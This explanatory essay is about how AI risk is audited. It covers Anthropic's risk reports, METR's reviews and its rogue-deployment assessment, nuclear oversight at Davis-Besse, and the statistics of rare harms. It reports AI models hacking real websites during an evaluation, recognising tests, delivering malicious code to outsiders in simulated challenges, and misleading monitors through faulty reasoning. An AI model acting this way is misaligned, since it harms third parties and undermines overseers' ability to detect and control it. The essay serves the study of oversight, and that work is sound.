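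The sub-claims are more informative. Anthropic gives four grounds for claim 3. Its experience with earlier models and its pre-release alignment tests each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how the company trained the current models. Anthropic combines these into "very unlikely". Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion only if they don't all depend on the same assumption, and to a large extent these do. Past experience and alignment tests are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have behaved in ways that revealed its misalignment, which is what claim 1 asserts. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false.

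One argument for claim 5 has four steps. To cause a catastrophe through an attack that staff could still reverse, a model would have to try many times. Many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then act in time. If each step were 90% certain and independent of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Laying out the steps lets a reader see which ones might fail. Mowshowitz doubts the detection step in particular, because models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access and hacked real websites three times, and the company noticed only during a later review.

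#### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated this kind of risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Anthropic's argument still supported "very low" for the eight pathways, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. The company chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. The main worries it listed were that models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, that they might change suddenly as they grow, and that some narrow forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

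Unlike a count of incidents, a judgement-based method can take account of doubts like these. But there is no rule for how much doubt should raise a rating by one step, so an equally honest assessor could have stayed at "very low" or raised the rating further. The two ratings are also not strictly comparable. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed "sabotage" and divided its argument differently, so a reader can't trace the change sub-claim by sub-claim.

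The August document is useful to outsiders even if they reject its verdict. It disclosed that Model 2 existed and, as The Next Web stressed, that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the eight claims, was glad that Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

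METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. It has usually seen more information than the public, under terms that changed between reviews.

#### October 2025

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR read Anthropic's full report and a critique by the company's internal stress-testing team, and interviewed key employees. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic (2025) removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse models or were commercially sensitive. METR had seen those passages and publicly endorsed the cuts, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers about the assumptions.

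METR rated 16 claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other two, and found no problem serious enough to overturn the conclusion that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic relied on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning during complex tasks, but METR thought a model could act on a bad motive without ever writing it down. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. The final review listed 12 problems, down from 23 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

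#### March and May 2026

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several sub-claims weak. It suspected that the model had recognised some tests as tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's judgement also rested partly on outcome evidence, as it said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

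METR's May review of the February report's section on automated research was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, but METR noted that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

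#### October and November 2026

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the eight claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after its comments. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they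 thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If the models are safe because they are weak, the verdict becomes less reassuring with each more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are now.

In November METR published two documents based on much fuller access. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Even a limit set in advance can need expert judgement if nobody can measure directly whether a system has passed it.

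The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that an auditor with wider access may have to withhold more of its evidence. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers know that METR had to make a judgement call but can't repeat it themselves.

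METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict on risk in all these reviews, even when it rejected much of the argument. This is consistent, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion and METR often had other evidence. But readers are supposed to accept a safety case because of its written argument, so when a reviewer rejects the argument but endorses the conclusion, the public is mostly relying on the reviewer.

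### Means, motive and opportunity

A reviewer who starts from the company's argument may overlook what the company left out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

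METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity, so strong evidence against any one of them would be reassuring. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so it planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

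The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. By contrast, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 tests before METR signed off on the final text. But METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could leave without the public finding out. Companies could redact or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Because its work depends on good relations with companies, METR also sometimes left out unflattering points that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Such dependence can distort any audit, including one based on counts.

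### Four levels of assurance

METR's reviewers worked from one document in October 2026 and from extensive internal data in November, but both results are titled "review". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had proposed addressing this problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which would indicate to readers how much confidence an audit can support.

At level 1, auditors examine particular systems over a limited period and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they see more of the organisation and its internal records, so they can check more of the company's statements. Level 3 moves further towards continuous access and independent checking. At level 4, verification is continuous and strong enough to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a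 near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 would need further research before they could be used.

The levels describe the audit, not the safety of the product. Auditors could conclude with great confidence from a level 4 audit that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model might have had only a level 1 audit. The main use of the levels is to stop a company from presenting a brief, restricted review as a thorough one.

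### Arguing for what one already believes

The most serious objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will usually convince themselves that it is. The standard example is an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, within minutes of refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

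Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers, including a fire risk that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades. The people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

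Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people look for evidence that supports what they hope to prove and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers already believe that they have built a safe system, so a document that restates their reasons adds little. Leveson wanted safety analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

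Both criticisms apply to AI companies, which write about products they have already spent heavily to build. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in its August report without changing its conclusions. He also thinks that dealing with eight chosen pathways gives little evidence about dangers that nobody listed. His example is a hack of the website Hugging Face that grew out of failures at OpenAI. Much of the harm from that hack was incidental rather than the model's aim, whereas Anthropic's analysis concentrates on intentional harm.

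Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod's thirty years of successful flying misled people as much as its safety case did, by making them more comfortable with the aircraft. A careful analysis would have found the hot duct near the fuel. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abandon them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would think about what could go wrong. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" means that the people who operate and maintain a system should do much of the work, rather than outside consultants. Anthropic writes its own reports, but the one from August is 186 pages long, which is not succinct.

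Leveson's advice can also become part of a case. The people making the case could employ a team to attack each sub-claim, publish the attacks that succeeded, and say in advance what would change their minds. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence on which its conclusion depended, so that readers would know which findings, if wrong, would overturn it. Anyone who has done this will find it harder to explain away unfavourable findings later.

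Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outsiders should worry less about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that third parties should investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions and learn which evaluators are competent. This would address bias among evaluators as well as companies, but companies would have to allow publication. Anthropic's redactions six weeks later showed how much they may withhold.

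British offshore regulation also prevents an operator from running a platform if the regulator finds its safety case inadequate, even if the platform is safe. AI companies' voluntary reports lack this protection. When METR found in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion about Opus 4.6, customers had already been using the model for months.

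## The case for combining counts and judgement

Counts and expert judgement tend to fail in different ways. An auditor who only counts will miss a danger that nobody has defined as an incident, and a reviewer who relies on impressions may be too lenient with a company that has a good reputation. Supporters of combined audits hope that each method will catch what the other misses. That works only if the two methods are reasonably independent, and American nuclear regulators have found that counts and judgement can easily influence each other.

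### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has assessed nuclear power plants under its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. The process divides safety into seven areas called cornerstones, such as preventing the events that start accidents and keeping the barriers around the fuel intact. Each quarter, plant operators report figures for 17 performance indicators, most of them counts, rates or percentages. NRC inspectors, including some based permanently at each plant, also record problems they find.

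The NRC did not expect the indicators to be enough by themselves. According to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the indicators sample a plant's performance but don't cover all of its design and operation, and a few serious events will probably happen with little or no warning. Inspectors have to cover problems that have no valid indicator, such as flaws in a plant's design.

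Each indicator and finding receives one of four colours. NRC staff choose a finding's colour by estimating how far the problem reduced the plant's safety margin, while fixed thresholds determine an indicator's colour. The last column of the table gives the thresholds for unplanned shutdowns, from the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*.

| Colour | Meaning | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation |
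|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance within the normal range | 3.0 or fewer |
| White | Outside the normal range, with a minimal loss of safety margin | Over 3.0 |
| Yellow | Still acceptable, with a significant loss of safety margin | Over 6.0 |
| Red | An unacceptable loss of safety margin | Over 25.0 |

To set the threshold between green and white, the NRC took each plant's worst recorded figure and chose a value that about 95% of plants had stayed within. This threshold mainly reflects what the industry had already achieved, although the agency also checked it against models of accident risk. For the higher thresholds, engineers fed worse and worse figures into models of sample reactors. Yellow begins where the estimated chance of damage to the reactor core rises by 1 in 100,000 a year, and red where it rises by 1 in 10,000. Some indicators had no clear effect in the models, so for those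 the NRC relied on existing legal limits or its staff's professional judgement.

The agency also tested the indicators on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already classed as superior, average, declining or poor. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were less useful for those classed as average, which included Davis-Besse in Ohio. The test compared the counts with the managers' judgement and did not check whether either could predict an accident.

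#### From a shutdown to an inspection

A scram is a sudden shutdown of a reactor, whether operators or automatic systems trigger it. To calculate the indicator, a plant uses its unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters:

rate = scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor was running

A typical reactor runs for about 7,000 hours a year. Three scrams in 7,000 hours give a rate of 3.0, which is green, but three in 6,000 hours give 3.5, which is white. GlobalSpec reported that the Callaway plant in Missouri had three scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and ran for fewer hours than usual that year, so the NRC increased its oversight of the plant.

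Under the NRC's procedure, inspectors compare the reported number with the plant's own separate event reports. The agency then enters the colours in a table called the Action Matrix, which has five columns of increasingly strong responses. Plants with only green results stay in the first column and receive the normal programme of inspections. A single white indicator or finding moves a plant to the second column, where the NRC does an extra inspection to find the cause. Under rules published by the NRC (2007), two white results or one yellow in the same cornerstone counted as a more serious decline. The last two columns cover widespread or persistent problems, and unacceptable performance.

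A plant can't escape the extra inspection by waiting for its figures to improve. Unit 2 of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee reported a white scram indicator on 22 April 2024. The indicator returned to green in the second quarter, but inspectors still examined the plant's response, finishing on 12 December, according to the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* inspection letter. The NRC used the count to decide where to look, and the inspectors then had to judge whether the plant had understood and fixed the cause.

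### What the NRC missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed.

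Davis-Besse had received only green ratings since the new process began. In April 2002, a month after the discovery, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year. The agency still rated Davis-Besse among the best performers in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group.

One indicator did cover leaks. The NRC allowed the plant to lose up to one gallon of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources, and the indicator would have turned from green to white above half a gallon. Until 1998 the plant lost about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. Leakage then rose as high as 0.8 gallons a minute, mainly because of a faulty valve, but the indicator did not yet exist. After repairs in 1999, leakage settled at between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, which was at least two and a half times the old level but well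 within the green band.

A threshold based on the plant's own history would have drawn attention to the change, but no leakage threshold could have reliably revealed the hole. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* noted that a leak too small for the plants' instruments to measure could cause boric acid to corrode steel by about four inches a year.

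The inspectors had better evidence than the indicator provided. Boric acid clogged the air coolers so badly that staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters normally needed replacing once a month, but at times they needed replacing every day, and they were collecting fine rust particles. In 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. A plant official told GAO that he had shown the photographs to one of the NRC's resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have considered the deposits significant at the time.

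The NRC's task force concluded that the agency's staff could have identified the problem by combining three facts. The leak had continued for years without anyone finding its source, steel was corroding somewhere in the building, and workers had found acid on the lid at three inspections in a row and had no convincing explanation for it. The resident inspectors knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000.

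Davis-Besse is a warning about combined systems because the count and the expert judgement weakened each other. NRC staff did not pursue the leak aggressively because it was below the limit. They also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so they inspected it less and asked fewer questions. Under the new process, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, and the leak no longer appeared in their reports. Judgement alone might have done no better, since the NRC had also rated the plant highly under the assessments it used before 2000.

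#### What changed afterwards

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, the task force called the damage preventable and made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. Many plants installed new lids made with more crack-resistant alloys.

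By 2007 the NRC was also assessing aspects of safety culture, such as how a plant made decisions and whether its staff felt free to raise concerns. If four or more findings had causes involving the same aspect, the agency treated them as a theme. Counting the inspectors' judgements in this way meant that several small problems could add up to a warning.

GAO thought the NRC still could not detect early signs of declining safety at a plant, and recommended a method for doing so. The NRC refused, arguing that this would involve it in managing the plants. The leakage indicator still turns white at half the permitted amount. Its current definition refers to "identified" leakage, which appears to exclude a leak like the one at Davis-Besse, whose source nobody had found.

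In 2026 the NRC decided to inspect less. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation and says that recent and proposed changes will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Since 18 May, staff have also used numerical thresholds and set questions to decide which problems are more than minor, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. The new screening should make inspectors more consistent, but they will also record fewer findings of very low significance, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Most such problems are minor, but at Davis-Besse the warning signs were several problems that each looked minor.

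### Publishing the evidence behind a verdict

GAO found that news of the symptoms at Davis-Besse never reached a technical specialist who might have recognised their importance. AI evaluators could reduce a similar risk by publishing their evidence as well as their verdicts, as Cotra recommends. Specialists elsewhere could then notice something the evaluators missed.

Cotra thinks the AI field is trying to verify claims before it has enough evidence to make good ones. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at those tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor who confirmed every claim would still leave some of those questions unanswered.

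Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding many ways to test them. Suppose the makers of the coding agent say that their monitoring is "strong". An evaluator could plant 200 harmful actions in the agent's sessions, find that the monitors catch 170, and publish the 85% catch rate with a description of the 30 they missed. Readers might disagree about whether 85% is good enough, but they would have the same evidence to judge, which a verdict of "adequate monitoring" alone would not give them.

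She expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so researchers rely on published reports, which are rarely detailed enough for them to copy a safety method and see whether it works on their own systems.
- Outside scientists could take part in setting safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they have less to gain than company employees from rapid progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
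- Readers could judge the evaluators. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one if everybody could see how the evaluator had reached its conclusion.

Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and companies will insist on removing trade secrets. When METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, it published an appendix on its methods but not its code or prompts. Readers also have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. She still believes that a careful reader of METR's report could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

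The first benefit may be the hardest to achieve, because companies would learn most from details that let them copy a rival's methods, and the rival has commercial reasons to keep those private. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted details that it thought could help other developers. Publication also doesn't settle who should act on the evidence. If 20 outside scientists disagree about whether 170 out of 200 is enough, somebody still has to decide whether the company can release the agent.

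### Several measures with expiry dates

A third proposal addresses the problem that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In summer 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argued in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that better tests can only delay this. They recommend "metrics pluralism", in which auditors use several measures that constrain one another, without merging them into one score.

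One measure can act as a check on another. Suppose the coding agent's makers reduce wrongly deleted files from 1.5 to 0.5 per million sessions by making the agent ask permission before every change. Users get tired of the questions, and the share who switch them off rises from 5% to 40%. An auditor who tracked only deletions would report an improvement. Tracking the permission setting as well would show that many users had lost a protection and that the improvement might not last. A single score that averaged the two figures could hide the problem.

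Gasser and colleagues want to "discipline judgment through structured plurality", so that experts still weigh several measures but find it harder to ignore an inconvenient one. For automated hiring, they suggest measuring how accurately a system identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it performs equally well on different sets of applicants.

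They also want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date, after which its measures lapse unless someone shows that they still work. Reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that all score about the same, or test results that improve while results in real use do not. They cite the Hubble Space Telescope as a cautionary example. Its main mirror was misshapen by just over two microns. Engineers had tested the mirror before launch, but they had miscalibrated the testing instrument and had no effective independent check.

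The NRC already follows part of this advice. It keeps its indicators separate and sometimes replaces them. In January 2025, for example, it replaced a measure of emergency sirens with one for the readiness of emergency facilities. But its indicators have no expiry dates, so anyone who wants to remove one has to argue for its removal. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, Riti (2026) asks the NRC to drop its count of scrams with complications, because the main scram indicator already includes those events and inspectors follow up every one. Riti adds that the complications count accounted for four of the eight questions about interpreting the rules that the NRC had received since 2022.

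If an indicator had an expiry date, the people who wanted to keep it would have to justify doing so. Regulators could more easily remove measures that no longer worked, but companies would also get a regular chance to lobby against measures that embarrassed them. Replacing a measure also interrupts the record that shows whether safety is improving. An auditor could limit this damage by using both the old and new measures for a year.

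More measures also produce more false alarms. If a safe product had a 5% chance of failing each of 17 independent measures, it would fail at least one 58% of the time (1 − 0.95^17). The NRC limits the harm from false alarms by responding to a single white result with only an extra inspection. It has had few alarms. Around the time of Callaway's white rating, 91 of the 93 US reactors were in the top category. Either nearly all of them were performing well or the thresholds had become too easy to meet, and we can't tell which from the colours alone.

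### When the count and the experts disagree

A combined audit needs a rule for when counts and judgement conflict. In the NRC's Action Matrix, the worse result prevails, so a white indicator stands even if an inspector has a good impression of the plant, and a green indicator can't cancel a white finding. NRC managers can depart from the matrix, but the agency lists these deviations in a public summary.

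Meehl and his collaborators found that experts overrule formulas too often, which is a reason to let them overrule a count only to be more cautious. Their mistakes then cause unnecessary inspections and delays instead of accidents. For example, a reviewer could fail the coding agent despite a passing incident rate because its makers had removed the permission step, but could not pass it if it had 2.3 incidents per million sessions and the limit was two.

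After Davis-Besse, NRC managers overruled their own criteria to be more cautious. They placed the plant under a special oversight procedure although it did not yet have the formal "significant finding" the criteria required. The task force agreed with their decision.

A few months earlier, the NRC had done the reverse and set aside an unfavorable risk estimate. In August 2001, it asked the operators of Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February, even though the agency's own estimate of the risk was higher than it generally accepted. GAO's consultants concluded that even this estimate was too low.

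The estimate came from a model, not a count of events, but an auditor could dismiss a count in the same way. The NRC had no guidance on how to weigh the estimate against other safety considerations, and it gave no rationale for its decision for more than a year. As a result, GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable. The NRC objected to GAO's description of how the agency had used the estimate and said that its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient.

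Companies can also lower a count before it is final by disputing which events belong in it. The makers of the coding agent might say that a user's vague instruction to "tidy up" gave it permission to delete a file. Some of these objections will be right, so the auditor has to hear them. The auditor can make the process fairer by asking someone outside the company to rule on doubtful cases without knowing how close the total is to the limit, and by publishing the rulings.

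Even a good rule for conflicts needs someone with the power to enforce it. The NRC can order a plant to close, whereas METR cannot stop a company from releasing a model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it in nine US auditing regimes. Public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or companies' claims were expensive to check. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, while private firms do more of the work on governance and security under public oversight.

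Stein and colleagues studied how these regimes divide the work but did not measure which of them prevent the most harm. Public authority does not guarantee a good decision. The NRC decided badly on Davis-Besse even though it had the legal power to close the plant and had its own inspectors based there.

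## Counting when serious harm is rare

Supporters of counting and supporters of expert judgement disagree about whether a record of events can support a claim about rare, severe harm. Much of the answer is arithmetic, starting with what an auditor can infer from a record that contains no harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose the coding agent runs for n sessions and never leaks a password. Assume that every session carries the same chance p of a leak, whatever happens in the others. The chance that all n sessions pass without a leak is then

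(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which luck of that kind would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an event doesn't occur in n trials, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is at most about 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who always uses it will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a particular agent has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

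To rule out that a harm occurs more often than once in 10 million sessions, the auditor therefore needs about 30 million sessions without it. The coding agent has 40 million sessions a year, so its makers could collect that many in nine months.

| Harm to rule out, if more frequent than | Event-free sessions needed | Time needed at 40 million sessions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 | 7 hours |
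| Once in 1 million | 3 million | 4 weeks |
| Once in 10 million | 30 million | 9 months |
| Once in 1 billion | 3 billion | 75 years |

A single leak raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the auditor would need about 47 million sessions to support the same claim about a rate of one in 10 million.

After a year with no leaks, the upper limit for the coding agent is 3 leaks in 40 million sessions. The auditor therefore can't rule out an average of three leaks in the following year, or thirty if use grows tenfold. A company might tolerate three leaked passwords a year, but if the harm could kill thousands of people, even one event would be far too many. The system's makers would then need a record with no such events that is many times longer than the period they want reassurance about.

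### What restarts the count

The rule of three assumes that p stays constant, which requires the same system in the same use. An update can change p a great deal. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models the rate rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

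The researchers could not tell how much of Mythos 5.1's improvement came from better behaviour and how much from being better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. Still, an auditor who assumed that GPT-5.5's clean record would carry over to its successors would have had no warning of what they did in the same test.

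If the coding agent's makers release a new version every two months, each version gets about 6.7 million sessions. After a year without leaks, the current version's own sessions support a claim of at most one leak in 2.2 million sessions, instead of the one in 13 million supported by the whole year's sessions. The makers could still count the old sessions if their updates were too small to make leaks more likely, but that is an engineering judgement that the old sessions can't establish.

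A new use, such as paying invoices, restarts the count too.

Sessions may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If one customer runs the same automated task a million times, the auditor learns a lot about that task but very little about any other. The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every event. If reviewers would catch only half of all leaks, a clean record supports a limit of 6 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. Anthropic's first search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, for example, missed one of the four it eventually found, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

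### Four incidents, then eight

Small counts also make trends hard to detect. Suppose the agent causes 4 serious incidents one year and 8 the next, with equal use. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 12 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of 8 or more falling in the second year would then be 794 in 4,096, or 19.4%. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, so an unchanged rate would produce a gap at least this wide about 39% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.39).

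The agent's incident rate may still have changed. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two years' rates runs from about 0.5 to 9, so the agent might be half as dangerous as before or nine times as dangerous. Even if its true rate had doubled, a test based on 12 incidents across both years would give a statistically significant result less than one time in five. With 4 incidents in the first year, the usual test would find an increase only if there were at least 13 in the second.

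With ten times as many incidents, the auditor could be confident that the increase was real, because a rise from 40 to 80 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The wrongly deleted files in the earlier example fall between these two cases. They rose from 10 to 22 a quarter over one year, and a standard test for trend gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the reviewer had some reason to worry.

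An auditor who finds 4 incidents in one period and 8 in the next would learn more by investigating all 12 than by comparing the totals. If 5 of the 8 had the same cause and none of the earlier 4 did, something has probably changed, even if the increase is not statistically significant.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight-control software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

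Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. In the first, engineers fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. Each bug causes failures less often than the one before, so it is harder to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

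The other shortcut was to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were unrelated, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But the failures are often related. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence at the level required would take as long as testing the whole system.

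AI companies make a similar assumption when they multiply the failure rates of different safeguards. If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000 and a monitor misses one case in 1,000, an auditor might conclude that harm gets through once in 10 million sessions. But if the monitor misses a tenth of the cases because the model's explanation misleads it too, the true figure is one in 100,000. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

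Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from a different direction. They asked what an engineer with no prior opinion should expect after software has run for a time t without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is

t ÷ (t + s)

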